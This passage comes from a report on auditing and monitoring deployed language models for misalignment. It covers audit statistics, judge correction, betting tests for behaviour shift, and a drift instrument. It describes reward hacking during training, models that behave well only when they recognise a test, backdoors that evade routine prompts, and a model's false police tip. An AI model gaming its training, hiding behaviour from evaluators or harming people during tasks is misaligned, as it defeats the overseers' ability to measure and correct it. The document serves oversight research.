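Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result, meaning no failures in 520 prompts, should change the odds between two failure rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate to about a fourteenth of their previous value. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it cuts them only to 77 percent of that value, while a single failure raises them by half. Clean audits are therefore good evidence against common failures but poor evidence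 against rare ones. Engineers faced this problem long before language models, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 on how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small probability of failure.

### Correcting a cheap score with a few labels

An operator who has a cheap score for every response, and audit labels for a few, can combine them. The method, prediction-powered estimation, uses the score for its volume and the labels to remove its bias:

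estimate = λ × (average score on unaudited responses) + average of (label − λ × score) on audited responses

Here λ is a weight that sets how much the estimate relies on the score. Suppose λ is 1 and an AI judge flags 5 percent of unaudited responses as misaligned. On 500 audited responses, the judge flags 6 percent but the auditors find 4 percent. The judge overstates the rate by 2 points, so the estimate is 5 − 2, or 3 percent. For any fixed λ, a consistent bias in the score cancels because it enters the two parts of the formula with opposite signs.

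The method makes the estimate less noisy. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies it to comparisons of translation systems. With the best weight and far more unlabeled than labeled text, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between score and label. A correlation of 0.3 removes 9 percent of the variance, and 0.8 removes 64 percent. An operator who would have needed 1,000 audits then needs 910 in the first case and 360 in the second for the same precision.

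Squaring removes the sign, so a score that falls when responses get worse is as useful as one that rises. This helps with a statistic like entropy, which rose in one model and fell in another when they gave false answers on request. The operator estimates λ from the labels, and the estimate is negative where the relationship is negative.

Rare failures are a bigger obstacle because the correlation shrinks as failures become rarer. The AI judge from the earlier cost example flags 90 percent of misaligned responses and 1 percent of harmless ones. For that judge, the table shows how many audits the combined method needs to match 1,000 audits used alone, assuming ample unaudited traffic. The last column uses the variance formula for a yes-or-no judge in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which fixes λ at 1.

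| Share of responses misaligned | Correlation of judge and label | Audits needed, best weight | Audits needed, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.91 | 170 | 174 |
| 2% | 0.76 | 426 | 599 |
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 992 | 99,100 |

When the failure rate is one in 10,000, nearly everything the judge flags is a false alarm. The best weight for the judge's output is then about 0.009, which is close to not using the judge at all. Giving it full weight makes the estimate far noisier than using audits alone.

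Output statistics do worse than this judge. If a statistic is on average one standard deviation higher on misaligned responses (an AUROC of 0.76), it reduces the number of audits needed by about 2 percent when 2 percent of responses are misaligned, and by only 20 percent when half are.

There is also a limit to how much a better judge can help when the model being evaluated is among the best. Dorner et al. proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

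### Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring

Zhang and colleagues used this estimator to build a monitor that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It calculates a lower confidence limit for the model's average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when that limit exceeds the highest plausible error rate in the reference period by more than a chosen tolerance.

In their language-model test, the monitor received at each step one question with a known answer and 15 with answers from another model. From step 200, the questions became too hard for the small Qwen model being monitored, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor using both sets of answers raised an alarm at about step 500, while one using only the known answers did so at about step 530.

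Both delays are long, partly because the average includes the first 200 good steps. The quality of the substitute labels mattered more than the choice between the two methods. With the weight adjusted continually, the monitor raised an alarm at step 509 using labels from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and at step 450 using labels from GPT-4.1. A third monitor, which used no known answers, raised no alarm during a similar test on images.

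These were honest errors, and they became common after the change. The experiment doesn't show how the monitor would perform on rare misconduct, where the substitute labels would correlate much less with the truth.

### Audits during training

Audits can also change what a model learns. Moya and colleagues proved that a training record alone can't separate correct responses from hacks, so they audit some of the accepted responses and use the labels to adjust each training step.

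1. The ordinary update moves the model's parameters in the direction that most increases acceptance by the verifier.
2. The audits identify some hacks, which gives a second direction, the one that most reduces the probability of those hacks.
3. The software removes from the second direction any part that lies along the first, and adds what remains to the ordinary update.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the ordinary update points along (1, 0), and the direction away from hacks is (−0.6, 0.8). The third step removes the −0.6, which leaves a correction of (0, 0.8). Without that step, the −0.6 would slow the growth in acceptance, and the model might lose correct responses along with the hacks. In a small simulation, the unprojected correction initially reduced both correct responses and hacks.

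For small steps, the projection doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Because the verifier accepts every correct response, reducing the share of hacks without changing that growth must increase the share of correct responses.

Moya and colleagues tried the correction on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary training had left only 2.2 percent of test responses correct. The correction raised this to 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted response and to 95.2 percent when they audited a random quarter. The improvement was very large for a modest number of labels, but the model was small and had one known kind of hack. The theoretical guarantee requires the audits to cover every hack the model produces and the correction to outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward. Partial audits can work if the hacks they find are similar enough to the others that one correction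 reduces both.

### Why the questions stay fixed

Random audits measure behavior on whatever users ask. If the share of misaligned responses rises from 1 to 2 percent, the model may have changed, or users may have started asking more of the questions it handles badly. Fixed questions rule out the second explanation, as they did when Chen and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4. They also allow a paired comparison, where the operator subtracts the old version's result from the new version's on each question to cancel out differences in difficulty between questions.

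Audits and fixed test questions can also be much more informative per response than random traffic. In an illustrative calculation by Kaur, one clean result on a test that 90 percent of unsafe models fail, but only 10 percent of safe ones, provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with a failure rate of 0.1 percent. A test that 90 percent of both groups fail provides no evidence, even though it catches just as many unsafe models.

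The grading has to stay fixed too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared AI judges on unchanging responses and found that scores could change just because the judge had changed. Stronger judges still favored longer answers and answers in certain positions. An operator who wants a better judge should keep the old responses and have the new judge grade them along with the new ones.

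### Betting on a difference

A company may want to compare two versions of a model continually and stop as soon as the evidence is clear. But each repeat of an ordinary statistical test adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each additional chart does. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a method called testing by betting to avoid this problem.

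The test sends each prompt to both versions, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for toxicity in most of their experiments. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the scores will differ in a particular way. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier results, chooses the bet. If b is the old version's score and b′ the new version's, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

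1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

Suppose φ assigns 0.2 to mild answers and −0.1 to toxic ones. If the old version's answer is mild and the new version's is toxic, wealth is multiplied by 1.3. In the reverse case, it is multiplied by 0.7. When the two versions behave alike, these outcomes are equally likely and the average factor is 1, so no strategy makes money in the long run. When the new version is more toxic, wins outnumber losses and wealth grows.

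The alarm goes off when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, which the bettor in this example would reach after 12 straight wins. If the model hasn't changed, Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. This is because a bettor who quits on reaching 20 still has an expected wealth of at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were greater than 5 percent, those successes alone would bring the expected wealth above 1. The operator can therefore check the wealth after every prompt and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate above 5 percent.

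To allow for small differences between the versions, the software divides each factor by exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance. If the average difference in φ between the versions is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the guarantee still holds. Richter and colleagues set ε using a benign control, in which they measured the effect of a harmless change, such as different sampling settings for the same model.

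The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the change:

- To test for any change at all, the researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B in stages. The test caught even the least altered versions almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 prompts, and caught more altered ones sooner.
- With ε set to the effect of different sampling settings, it compared Llama 3 with five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. It detected all five in every run of 4,000 prompts. One of them had become more toxic than a model that somebody had deliberately trained to refuse less.
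- With ε set to the effect of adding examples to the prompt, it distinguished Llama 3's translations from those of a better translation model in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

The test's false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent when unchanged models were compared with themselves. But the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger. It also requires a program to score the behavior of interest, and such a program is hard to build for deception.

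### An instrument with a known error

A test that finds no change is hard to interpret unless its users know how large a change it could have missed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first checked the instrument's consistency, then tested it against changes of known size.

The main set has 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings. One example is whether the model would decline access or resources that its task doesn't require. A second set of 30 covers acceptance of human oversight, and a third contains 35 harmful requests. An AI classifier labels each answer as aligned or not.

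In the null test, every model answered every question twice. Nothing had changed between the two rounds, so any difference was noise. Across 40 models and settings, the self-interest results typically differed by about 3 percentage points between rounds, and the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. The classifier contributed 2 to 16 percent of it, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

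To get models with known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share with subtly harmful answers. The control model had the same training but with only correct answers. With reasoning on, the self-interest questions could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in Qwen four times out of five. For Qwen with reasoning off, and for Llama, the smallest detectable shift on the self-interest and oversight questions was between 6.5 and 11 points. Detecting shifts half as large would take four times as many questions.

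The table shows how the harmful answers affected behavior. The first three rows give the change in aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning mode | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
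| Harmful medical answers, Qwen reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

When Qwen reasoned before answering, its answers showed no detectable change up to a harmful share of 75 percent. With the same parameters but reasoning switched off, the share of aligned answers was 30 points lower. Allowing at most 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of that drop.

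A likely explanation is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so the training mainly changed how the model answers directly. The model doesn't appear to have been concealing a plan, as Kaplan's classifier flagged misaligned reasoning before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases at the 75 percent share. Whatever the cause, a company that tests with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money is deploying behavior it hasn't tested.

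The rate at which the model reached its token limit before answering did change with fine-tuning. The original Qwen almost never reached the limit, but it did so at least once on 30 percent of questions after fine-tuning on correct advice and on 40 percent after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Counting these cases requires no judge and would have shown that somebody had altered the model, but most of the rise also occurred with the harmless training.

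Averaging can hide a change in test results, as it can in traffic. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behavior, the overall score showed no clear change after fully harmful training, although aligned answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points. An operator should report each kind of behavior separately, which requires enough questions about each.

### Models that recognize a test

Santos-Grueiro proved that if a model can recognize a test, its good behavior in tests doesn't establish that it behaves well elsewhere. Kaplan's questions are easy to recognize as tests, and two AI judges rated their resemblance to one at 6 out of 7 on average. The questions that looked most like tests showed as much drift as the others, which suggests that recognition didn't shape these results. But Kaplan didn't intend the training to produce a model that hides its behavior, and the experiments didn't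 include one.

Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. As Kaur points out, if a model follows one policy in every conversation it classifies as a test, its answers in those conversations can reveal only that policy. The 3/n rule would then apply only to the model's behavior during tests.

An evaluator can make tests harder to recognize by drawing questions unpredictably from real use. A developer could also substitute an aligned model whenever an auditor runs a test. Richter, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) consider this case in an earlier workshop paper with the same title as the betting-test paper. They propose that the regulator pose as an ordinary customer and keep testing throughout the model's life. Random audits of real traffic are also hard to recognize, because the operator chooses which responses to check after the model has written them.

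Test questions also become less useful once they appear in training data, because a model can learn the expected answers without changing its behavior elsewhere. The operator can hold some questions back and replace them from time to time, running the old model version on the new questions too so that the versions can still be compared.

### A daily budget

Output statistics, random audits and fixed test questions miss different failures, so an operator can use them together. The operator can use the statistics to choose which responses to examine closely, and audit a random sample of the rest to catch failures that leave the statistics unchanged. The operator can also run the fixed questions on each release before it reaches customers.

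In the earlier example, 100 of a million daily responses are misaligned. If the operator employs three reviewers for eight hours each, and each response takes five minutes to review, they can review 288 a day. A first scan with 40 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate sends 10,039 responses to the AI judge, which passes 136 on to the reviewers. The fixed questions are Kaplan's 395 wordings. Both the old and new versions answer each wording twice with reasoning on and twice with it off, which gives 3,160 answers. The table shows a day when a new version is released.

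| Use | Read by the AI judge | Read by people | Hours | Misaligned responses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged by the scan | 10,039 | 136 | 11.3 | 36 |
| Random audits | 0 | 100 | 8.3 | 0.01 on average |
| Fixed questions | 3,160 | 52 | 4.3 | Depends on the release |

At the 5 cents per reading assumed earlier, the judge costs about $660. In the last row, people do 52 reviews to check the judge's grading. On days without a release, they can do random audits instead.

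The random audits guard against failures that the scan doesn't respond to at all. If a release made 5 percent of responses flattering, 100 audits would have a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one of them, provided the auditors were looking for flattery. For rare failures, the audits give only a loose limit. At this rate they would find one misaligned response every 100 days, and 30 days of clean audits would show only that fewer than about 1,000 responses a day are misaligned, a limit ten times the true number.

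Finding 36 misaligned responses depends on a first scan that works better than most output statistics have. At the same false positive rate, token probability would have caught about 2.5 percent of Qwen's deceptive answers. With that scan, the judge would still read about 10,000 responses, but people would find about two misaligned ones a day, compared with about one if the 10,000 were chosen at random. A weak statistic is still worth using to choose what the judge reads, since it costs almost nothing, but the operator should expect it to double the number of misaligned responses found, not increase it 40-fold.

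Knowing which actions matter may help reviewers better target audits. Random audits would almost certainly have missed the false police tip, but a simple search for submitted web forms would have flagged it for review the same day.
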